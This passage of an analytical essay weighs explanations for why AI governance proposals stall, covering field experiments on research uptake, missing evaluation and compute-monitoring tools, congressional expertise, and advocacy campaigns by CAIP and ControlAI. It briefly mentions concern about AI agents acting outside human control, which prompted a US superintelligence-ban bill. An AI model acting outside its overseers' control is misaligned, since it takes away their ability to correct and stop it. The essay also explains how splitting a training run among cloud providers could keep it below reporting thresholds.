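- The officials in charge are good at management and politics, and committed to the goals.
- Organised groups, key legislators and the courts support the policy throughout. President Biden's reporting rule lost its political support when the presidency changed hands.
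- Other policies and economic changes don't push it down the list of priorities. A recession could do this to a safety agency's budget.

They added that a law should provide enough money, rank its goals and contain few veto points, meaning places where somebody can block it. Money can buy staff and training, but changing officials' attitudes is harder.

The list is sensible, but like the state case studies, it is based only on successes, so researchers can't tell which of its conditions were present in failures too. Several conditions, especially lasting support, are also easier to check afterwards than in advance.

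This list is in tension with the theories about getting a law adopted. Ambiguity helps a policy entrepreneur, because people with different aims can each see what they want in a proposal, but it leaves the agency that implements the law unsure what to enforce. It also makes evaluation less useful, since officials can interpret the results of a vague programme however they like. Researchers who advise only on adoption could therefore make implementation worse. This is a good reason to study the whole policy process, as Perry and Uuk proposed.

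### Limits of the proposal and later research

Perry and Uuk admitted that their coverage was limited. They kept the five-stage model despite Sabatier's criticism, noting that other scholars still defend it. They left out several theories, including punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability alternate with sudden change, and policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another. They also wrote only about federal republics.

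Their most serious omission is international governance. Many of the proposals in their own literature review were for treaties or global regimes, and no world legislature exists to pass them. A policy window would have to open in several countries at about the same time. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith have since studied what companies, campaign groups and other non-state actors want from international AI regulation, using the EU AI Act as their case. Their study helps, but the EU has a parliament, courts and a body that proposes laws, so it is more like a federal republic than like negotiations between the United States and China.

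Later researchers have used surveys, experiments, case studies and analysis of news coverage to gather far more evidence than Perry and Uuk had. Much of it comes from political scientists explaining past government decisions. Jacobson and colleagues come closer to giving advice, since knowing what triggers partisan conflict could help someone draft a bill. It is still hard to find a study that takes one AI proposal, uses these theories to predict what a legislature would do to it, and redesigns it accordingly.

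### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

The case for the subfield depends on the premise that the way governments work limits policy more than a lack of information does. Researchers can test this premise, and two field studies from outside AI are relevant to it.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities on an experiment about officials' beliefs. They offered 764 officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results. Most changed their beliefs afterwards, though about a quarter did not. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than statistical theory would recommend.

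In a larger experiment, researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The 37.9 percent who came heard an instructor present trials showing that such letters raise revenue, and left with a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to track adoption.

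Comparing mayors who came with those who stayed away would mislead, because keener mayors are more likely to come. The researchers instead used the random invitations:

effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not invited) ÷ (attendance if invited − attendance if not invited)

They estimated that attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7 percent in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21. The invitation raised attendance by about 37 points, which implies a gap in reminder use of only about 4 points between invited and uninvited municipalities. A campaigner who can invite politicians but not make them come should expect an effect closer to 4 points.

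The result is evidence against the view that politicians ignore research. But it doesn't show that information alone is enough, because the mayors heard about the research from an organisation they trusted, at an event they were already attending, and saw an example of the letter. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a plain recommendation, without any evidence, would have worked as well.

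### What American cities did with their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) studied governments that already had the information. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments apply psychology. Most tested small changes to letters, emails or other messages, such as a simpler demand for an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the trials and received the results. The researchers later asked every department whether it had used a tested version after its trial ended.

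In 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent, it had. The strength of the evidence made little difference:

| Comparison | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result, not statistically significant or significant | 25% | 30% |
| Size of effect, bottom or top third | 17% | 38% |
| Smaller or larger city | 22% | 32% |
| Original city contact had left or stayed | 19% | 33% |
| Message was new or already existed | 12% | 67% |

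Only the last difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. Cities adopted the improved letter in 14 of the 21 cases where they had sent a similar one before the trial, but kept using the letter in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had introduced a new one. That gap is 55 percentage points, while academics and practitioners who forecast the results expected 11.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy because someone already has the job of sending it, whereas usually nobody had the job of sending a new letter after the trial. The gap was about the same for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so cost is a less likely explanation. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, which makes general competence a less likely explanation too. But the split between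 new and existing letters was not random, so some unmeasured difference may explain part of the gap.

Evidence did seem to matter once cities had a way to act on it. Among trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90 percent of those with statistically significant results (apparently 9 of 10) and 45 percent of the others (apparently 5 of 11), though these numbers are very small. When the researchers asked city officials what would help, they ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

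They also re-examined the Brazilian data. The session seemed to be far more persuasive to municipalities that already sent letters than to others, although the estimate is imprecise and another model fits the data about as well. If their reading is right, both studies suggest that information changes policy mainly where somebody can use it without building anything new.

### From city letters to national AI law

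Neither study involved a contested policy. Reminder letters are cheap and a Brazilian mayor can order them alone, while the American cities had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. A national AI law has to pass committees and legislative chambers and often survive court challenges, and some of the world's richest companies may oppose it. Hjort and colleagues warn that changed beliefs may be less likely to change policy when the policy is expensive, difficult or politically sensitive.

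Harder policies could be adopted more or less often than the 27 percent found for the letters. The letters may have failed partly because they were too trivial for anyone senior to care about. After a serious AI accident, a head of government might give a bill the priority that the city officials wanted.

The kind of information also differs. Mayors learned how much a tested letter had raised tax payments, but no trial has shown how much a licensing law reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Legislators therefore have to rely on arguments, forecasts and experience with other technologies. If politicians respond to large studies, AI governance researchers lack some of the evidence most likely to persuade them.

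The finding about existing routes is the most likely to carry over, because large bureaucracies also depend on routines. It suggests adding AI duties to work an agency already does, such as a new question in an existing safety inspection, before asking for a new agency. Subsystem shopping in the American states worked in a similar way. But existing agencies may have no authority over AI developers and no staff who understand their models. In that case, a law that adds to their duties would be easier to pass but would achieve little.

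*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment closer to lawmaking. Working on behalf of a caucus in a southern state legislature, Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in person on real bills, choosing at random who received research on which bill. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that interviewed him about the experiment, introduced his findings as "an optimistic account of lawmakers". It also reported that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change position. Perry and Uuk had made the same point about where influence lies. If this holds for AI, a researcher with one good briefing should find out which committee member the others listen to and brief that person first.

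## The view that the tools and public expertise are missing

On this view, AI proposals stall because they require measurements, checks or people that governments don't have, so even a well-briefed legislator can vote for a rule that nobody is able to carry out. A clearer strategy or a better understanding of committees would not fix this shortage.

### What the policies assumed

Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and Undheim made this case in a position paper, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024). They compared what engineers could do at the time with policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, including the EU AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. They found mismatches at every level they examined: data, computing power, models and deployment.

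The most serious mismatch is in model evaluation. The AI Act and the executive order both told developers to evaluate powerful models for dangerous abilities, but Soder explained in *The Need for Technical Research & Expertise in Support of AI Governance* that no evaluation existed for many of the risks. Where evaluations did exist, researchers were often unsure what they measured. For example, a model might pass a written virology exam and still be no help to a beginner in a laboratory.

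The other levels have similar problems. The AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but there is no agreed way to measure this across trillions of words. The executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but officials had no independent way to find unreported ones. Policymakers also wanted AI-generated content to carry watermarks, signals that software can detect but people can't notice. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) thought it unclear whether existing watermarks would achieve what policymakers wanted or survive improvements in AI.

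Governments had already approved all three documents by June 2024, when the position paper came out. The missing tools had not prevented adoption, so the survey is better evidence about the gap after adoption than about the gap before it. It can't show how many other proposals were dropped because somebody pointed out that they were unenforceable.

The paper urged machine learning researchers to prioritize the tools that policies already assume exist. It also urged them to work more closely with policymakers, because governments need technical people to inform rules, turn them into standards and enforce them.

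### A map of the missing tools

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* largely responds to the first request. Its 33 authors include Ben Garfinkel, who told Flynn in 2017 that the field could not yet list the scenarios it needed to plan for. The paper defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support effective AI governance. This includes a test that lets an inspector check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not training the model to refuse them, which is AI safety work.

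They arranged the problems in a grid. The columns are targets (the parts of an AI system that a policy might act on), and the rows are capacities (what a regulator or outside researcher needs to be able to do). The table gives one example from each cell.

| | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find illegal or harmful training data | Tell AI training from other work | Test abilities reliably | Measure effects on society |
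| Access | Let outsiders study data without breaching privacy | Give researchers enough computing power | Let outsiders examine a model | Let outsiders study records of use |
| Verification | Confirm which data trained a model | Check where a chip is | Confirm that a model has the properties its developer claims | Identify AI-generated content |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft | Make models hard to modify for harmful uses |

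Two other capacities apply to every column: turning principles into technical requirements and monitoring the industry as a whole. Reuel and colleagues did not claim that all these tools are feasible. They also warned that some of the aims conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to protect, and that a government could use chip monitoring to spy on legitimate users.

Assessing data matters for copyright, privacy and rules against harmful material. A developer with full access to a dataset can easily find social security numbers, because they follow a pattern. Copyright violations are harder to identify, since someone has to judge how similar two texts are and what the developer intends to do with them. The size of datasets is also a problem. One of the better search tools for training data covered 1.6 terabytes, while FineWeb, a widely used collection of English text, takes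 up 45 terabytes.

A regulator without access to a model's training data has to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. One method checks whether the model is unusually confident about a particular passage, which suggests that the passage was in its training data, but such methods are not robust. Removing harmful data can also reveal where it is. For example, the image dataset LAION-5B is a list of links, so anyone could find the harmful images by comparing the lists from before and after a clean-up. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer's account.

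The cell for assessing computing power matters for export controls and compute thresholds. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. NVIDIA's A100 chip scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. NVIDIA then sold the A800, a version with the same score that exchanged data at only 400. It was a top seller in China until officials closed the loophole a year later by dropping the data limit. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scored well below 4,800 but had very fast memory, which helps to run a trained model.

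Officials can fix a definition like this, though perhaps a year late each time. Recognising a training run is harder. A company that rents out computing power can estimate its size:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

If a customer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, and each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If the customer splits the work equally among four companies, each sees about 7.8 × 10^24 operations and has no reason to suspect that the run exceeds either threshold. The companies also have to distinguish training from other heavy computing without reading their customers' data, and a customer can disguise the pattern of use.

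Regulators still depended on developers for this information in December 2026, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. Tests of models have improved more, and for at least one risk, hacking, a government body can produce a figure that legislators could use. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability between the leading closed models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

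### Expertise in the legislature

Even good tools need people who can use them. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that AI governance institutions need some technical staff of their own, because an institution that can't verify technical claims may hand power to somebody else. For the US Congress, that is often the company selling the technology, and the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) criticises this dependence.

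Congress had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. The office studied subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. Its board included six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Its reports set out options without recommending one. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and it refused.

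People disagree about why the office closed. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Moran blames the conservative movement and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, for shutting down a successful source of independent advice. Erica Goldman, who went through the office's archives for the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), thinks it earned both parties' trust but too few members used it. Both could be right, since few members would have defended an office they didn't rely on when a new majority wanted cuts. Goldman's account also fits the experiments in Brazil and American cities, where research seemed to change policy mainly when somebody was already in a position to use it.

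In October 2026, five House members from both parties introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. One of them, Sean Casten, said he was confident about judging energy technology but not cybersecurity or gene drives, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which should make it more useful to members drafting a bill. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office could borrow scientists and engineers for up to a year, and that similar bills had failed. The bill contains no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, a tiny part of the federal budget, so cost seems unlikely to be what has stopped Congress.

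Fellowships are a quicker way to bring in expertise. Programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, and Horizon also places them in agencies. But fellows may leave just after learning how their host office works, and the proposed office's borrowed staff might do the same.

Others want a temporary body. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts that would first report after six months. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the White House has a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Either body could inform a law, but neither would still exist to answer questions when Congress amended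 it.

### Expertise in the agencies

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced models. The American one, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 and leave nothing for computing.

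The American centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some critics fear that this will let politicians soften the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more attention and money. The centre has already stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In June, however, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced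 by House Science*, 2026).

By contrast, the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, partly to develop technical standards, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's new vice-chair is Jade Leung, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In 2017 she asked Flynn where research on policy mechanisms fitted into his scheme.

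This contrast weakens the claim that expertise is simply missing. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and far more technical talent than Britain, but spends much less on its institute. If a government could end a shortage with a modest budget, the shortage is largely a result of its priorities, which is closer to CeSIA's argument about political will. This reasoning doesn't apply to tools that nobody has invented.

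### Regulating before the tools exist

Governments often regulate first and get the tools later. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent within about five years, though no car on the market could meet the targets. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters widely in 1975 and, after several postponements, met the targets for two of the pollutants by 1981. If Congress had waited for the technology, carmakers would have had much less reason to develop it.

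AI policy has similar cases. Export controls showed that the first chip definition was weak, and compute thresholds gave Anthropic a reason to disclose its figures. Legislators can also write laws that allow for progress. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as tests improve.

The comparison with cars is limited because inspectors in the 1970s could already measure exhaust and knew when a car failed. They lacked a way to make the exhaust cleaner. With AI, the measurement itself is often missing, so a company could comply with the law by passing a poor test while its model remained dangerous. Regulating early works better when officials can at least recognise failure.

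A second objection is that calls for better evidence can be a way to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued this in 2025 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, citing the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which had used such calls to put off regulation. They also argued that holding AI rules to a very high standard of proof would mean neglecting risks that are hard to study in advance. They wanted the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example through model registers, outside assessments and incident reports. Casper also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which lists the missing tools, and listing them is consistent with refusing to wait for them.

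People who ask for evidence may have good reason to, because a rule based on a bad measure can do harm and a tentative number can last a long time, as the figure of 10^26 has. One way to tell whether they are stalling is to see whether they also support the means of collecting evidence. Baird wanted six months of study but thought the government should immediately require safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies. The White House has asked for reports on AI's risks, but its own testing centre has stopped publishing, which leaves Congress with less evidence whatever the reason.

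### When tools are the real obstacle

A missing tool is the main obstacle to a proposal if the proposal would go ahead once someone supplied the tool. That doesn't seem to be the case for mandatory DNA screening. Many companies that make DNA already screen their orders voluntarily, so a workable tool exists, but the United States still has no rule requiring all of them to use it. Better screening software might catch more dangerous orders, but it probably wouldn't lead to such a rule.

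Before a rule is adopted, a missing tool is probably the obstacle if opponents object that a regulator can't detect some violation and drop the objection when engineers show that it can, but probably not if they immediately find another objection. After adoption, the best evidence that tools are missing would be an agency that has legal authority, money and qualified staff but gets contradictory results whenever it retests the same model. If an agency has a reliable test but nobody to run it, the problem is staffing.

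The argument about tools is most convincing for a treaty that limits AI training. Two governments might want such a treaty and still refuse to sign, because each fears that the other could hide a large training run by splitting it among several data centres. If the governments signed soon after inspectors showed that such runs could be detected, that would be strong evidence that the lack of a detection tool had kept them from signing.

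## The view that too few people draft and argue for proposals

DNA screening already had a workable tool when the Nucleic Acid Screening Act was before Congress in 2024. The bill, which did not pass, would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group that never had more than ten employees, said it was the only organisation to endorse the bill publicly.

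Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, that the field has plenty of good ideas but too few people who write them up as law and take them to politicians. He had a direct interest in this conclusion. His first post asked for donations to keep CAIP from closing within about a month (it closed in 2025), and later posts urged funders to move money from research to advocacy.

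### Why more research would not help

Green-Lowe starts with the head of an AI company deciding when to release a model. An early release brings the company profit and market share, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Carmakers once had similar reasons to leave out seat belts. He thought researchers already understood this problem well enough, and that only political effort could change the incentives, through a law or some other binding rule.

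He also found that many politicians lacked far more basic information than research papers provide. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not protect employees of AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

He ranked work by its distance from the decision. Legislators and regulators change companies' incentives directly. Advocates are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on proposals or suggest new ones are three, and general theory is four. By this measure, a paper on whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations is three steps away, and it has no effect unless somebody drafts the bill and somebody else persuades a legislator to sponsor it.

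The ranking matters because work that supports advocates does more good when there are more of them. If a study made each of 1,000 advocates 1 percent more effective, it would do as much good as hiring ten more. With only 56 advocates, it would do about as much good as hiring one person half-time.

This reasoning is sound for work people use once, such as surveying a building site, one of Green-Lowe's examples. But advocates in several countries can use the same study for years, so counting only those working in Washington today understates its value. Green-Lowe's answer depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 would not produce working regulations until about October 2027, and that building a mass movement first would delay them until 2030. If dangerous systems arrive before then, it matters little that people could still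 use a study later.

### How he counted researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted the staff of organisations working on American AI governance, mainly using the organisations' websites and sometimes LinkedIn. He classed people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or similar jobs as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. This gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

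He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and anyone who wanted to leave all decisions to companies. He also left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Including them would lower the ratio to 3.1. Including the 64 researchers he found at three British organisations, whose work often applies to the United States, would raise it to 4.8. The imbalance therefore remains under some reasonable changes to the rules. Most readers cannot check his individual judgements, though, because he offered the list only to people he trusted.

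Job titles are a bigger problem, because they don't show how much time researchers spend talking to policymakers. Green-Lowe acknowledged that researchers do some of this work. When he assumed that they spend 10 percent of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio was still almost three to one. If they spent 30 percent, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 to one. The true share is hard to know, because a think tank that works mostly through private memos, as CeSIA does, would look like a research organisation on its website.

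Even an accurate ratio of researchers to advocates could not show how many advocates the field needs. Estimating that number requires evidence about whether adding an advocate would change more decisions than adding a researcher.

### Three reasons for waiting

Flynn had wanted most advocacy to wait until the strategy was clearer. Green-Lowe answered this and two related arguments for delay.

The first is that nobody yet knows which policies are robustly good. Green-Lowe thought this had been reasonable when the field was new. By 2025, he argued, it was clear that the head of a company should have to consult somebody else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He supported this with a rough calculation. If a life is worth $1 million and a law has a 0.1 percent chance of saving a billion people, its expected benefit is:

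0.001 × 10^9 lives × $10^6 = $10^12, or $1 trillion

Green-Lowe put the cost of CAIP's proposals at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. But his calculation assumes that the law has no similar chance of increasing the risk, and people who want to wait are unsure about that. He argued separately that modest rules would not drive developers abroad, create an oligopoly or lead to nationalisation. He is convincing on the cost of audits, since a company that can spend a billion dollars on training can afford a million for an audit. His case is weaker for policies that change the competition between countries. Muehlhauser, whose doubts he was answering, had by 2023 named some policies that he "tentatively" thought would help.

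The second argument is that AI safety advocates don't yet know how to win. Green-Lowe replied that people learn politics by practising it, and that writing papers is poor practice. Beginners could start with less controversial policies or in state legislatures, where they would face less competition.

The third is that the movement has too few senior politicians to staff a large campaign. He thought money could solve this. Groups could offer multiyear contracts, pay recruiters about 20 percent of a new employee's salary, and train people. CAIP's history suggests that hiring well is harder than that. A former employee later wrote that hiring too quickly was probably its biggest mistake, because it left people in unsuitable jobs and the group without enough technical expertise. But CAIP also had an uncertain budget, which makes good hiring harder, so its experience doesn't show what a well-funded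 group could do.

### What happened to the orphaned policies

Green-Lowe called a proposal orphaned if nobody was drafting it in full or taking it to the people who could adopt it. He listed eleven examples. By December 2026 their fortunes had diverged:

| Proposal | What he thought was missing | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits | Text for a company's charter | No known adoption by a leading developer |
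| Antitrust waiver for talks on safety standards | A letter for the Justice Department to sign | No publicly known waiver |
| Strict liability for harm caused by AI | A bill for every state | A federal product-liability bill appeared in 2025. EU rules covering software apply from 9 December 2026 |
| Visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | American policy moved the other way, with a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas |
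| Compulsory insurance | Minimum cover and a sample policy | Some insurers sell cover for AI agents, but no law is known to make frontier developers buy it |
| Public grants for safety research | A costed plan for Congress | Britain's AI Security Institute gives grants. The US AI Action Plan called for research on controlling AI |
| International crisis hotline | Staff, powers and a treaty text | No publicly known agreement |
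| Monitoring of computing power | Inspectors, penalties and costs | Congress has had a bill on locating chips since May 2025 |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | A treaty text and a US policy | Several governments had submitted a draft protocol in 2023, but there is no binding global ban |
| Industry standards | Promises to follow the US government's voluntary framework, and ways to check them | California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they use recognised standards |
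| Access to models for outside researchers | Who gets access, and on what terms | The EU's voluntary code of practice covers free access for independent evaluators |

Four of the eleven proposals, those on liability, grants, standards and access, have been at least partly adopted somewhere. Drafts exist for two more, on chip monitoring and autonomous weapons. The remaining five are not known to have been adopted, and visa policy has moved away from what was proposed.

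This is a better record than the word "orphaned" suggests, but it isn't clearly a success for the people Green-Lowe wanted to recruit. European officials had finished the liability rules before he wrote, and work on the code of practice and SB 53 had already begun. Diplomats had drafted a protocol on autonomous weapons, although he believed no government had. His list is therefore a better guide to what American AI safety groups were neglecting than to what governments were doing. The hotline and the antitrust waiver fit his description best, since both seem useful to many people and neither has an obvious sponsor.

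### Objections and replies

One reader objected that a field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because most ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful. The reader quickly rated the eleven proposals and thought only four were robustly good: the windfall clause, the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring. Among the others, visas for researchers might help spies, and insurance might make companies more careless. Green-Lowe accepted that the field could reasonably propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but not that it should spend five or ten times as long proposing them, since having an idea should be quick compared with drafting a law. He also knew of no organisation that compared general proposals, chose a few and turned them into bills.

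His reply works for ideas that are easy to judge. Finding out whether compulsory insurance would make developers more careful could take years of research, and a drafter who skipped that work might write an excellent bill for a bad policy. Still, drafting exposes some problems that research misses. When CAIP wrote its model law, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office, and CAIP learned that the standards agency it had in mind did not want to enforce anything.

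A second objection is that researchers would make poor advocates. Green-Lowe partly agreed, writing that the best advocates are usually extroverts who read other people's feelings quickly and that few researchers are like this, but he still wanted many of them to switch to advocacy. Samuel, a former safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group, made this switch and now leads ControlAI's work in Canada. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) gives his account of briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement. His case shows that researchers can make this switch, but not how often it works, because those who tried advocacy and failed are less likely to write about it.

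Advocates may also hinder each other by promoting different policies. A commenter from CeSIA complained that "everyone is pushing their own idea", and suggested that groups form a coalition around limits on unacceptable risks, or concentrate on explaining the risks, since more people agree on those than on solutions. Green-Lowe had tried to coordinate American groups and found it only somewhat helpful, because they have different funders, principles and interests. For example, ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, while CAIP promoted compulsory audits. CAIP chose audits because congressional staff responded to talk of a ban with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

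The most serious objection is that advocacy can provoke a backlash. Another commenter argued that this had already happened when advocates persuaded the Biden administration to act. In the commenter's view, that success, rather than any clumsiness, turned Republicans against policies on which they had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agreed that relying on an executive order had been careless, and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. He doubted that the opposition would last, since Republican staff still seemed open to reducing catastrophic risks. He also argued that waiting would not avoid a fight, because companies would oppose a serious bill whenever it appeared.

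California's experience gives his view some support. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced models, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, so the first defeat did not prevent a second attempt. But Jacobson and colleagues found that bipartisan opportunities became rarer as AI grew more politically charged. Advocacy could contribute to that even if each campaign is polite and careful.

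### What campaigns have achieved

In about two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, published a complete model law and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, and the former employee wrote that nobody really knows what impact CAIP had. CAIP mainly aimed to build relationships that would matter in a crisis, so it lost much of what it had been building when it closed.

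More evidence comes from ControlAI's British campaign, which began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three full-time staff working on it. They emailed legislators, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About half of the briefed legislators who had not already supported the campaign did so afterwards. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* had reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025.

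lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight others and ranked its recruitment speed "at or near the top". Their figures allow a closer look at four of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Supporters | Months | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
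| ControlAI, all UK legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | 5.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 3.7 |

The Westminster row is the fairer comparison, because the other three campaigns counted only members of the national parliament. On that measure ControlAI was quick for its size but slower than the People's Pledge, though its subject was much less familiar and it had no famous supporters at the start.

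Signatures don't reliably predict whether a policy will be adopted. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI had in May, yet its bill stalled in January 2025. The Big Ask did lead to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, but a coalition of more than 100 organisations backed it, and about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. ControlAI's statement also asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems, so a Labour member could sign it without opposing the party's stated policy. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, so fewer than half of the remaining legislators might sign.

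Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and with contributing to hearings on superintelligence in Canada. In March 2026, eleven MPs backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI had advised on the amendment, which the House of Commons had not considered by early May.

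In September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had proposed the amendment, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, another of the campaign's supporters, would lead a debate on the subject.

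Britain is therefore a partial test of Green-Lowe's explanation. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says the group wrote a full bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. The proposal therefore isn't orphaned, but it hasn't become law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far its rules should go. Two years is a short time for such a campaign, since the Big Ask took three and a half, so the lack of a law doesn't refute Green-Lowe's explanation. It does suggest that drafting and advocacy are not enough while ministers disagree.

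American politics has moved in a way Green-Lowe did not expect. Little more than a year after he described the blank stares, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, but there is no public evidence that the briefings led to the bill. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* linked the bill to growing concern about AI agents acting outside human control. The briefings may have helped some legislators interpret incidents involving such agents, or the incidents alone may have been enough to prompt the bill.

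## The view that organised interests decide more than research does

A bill can have a sound strategy, workable tools and skilled advocates, and still fail because the companies it would regulate have the means to stop it. On this view, better or more practical research would change little.

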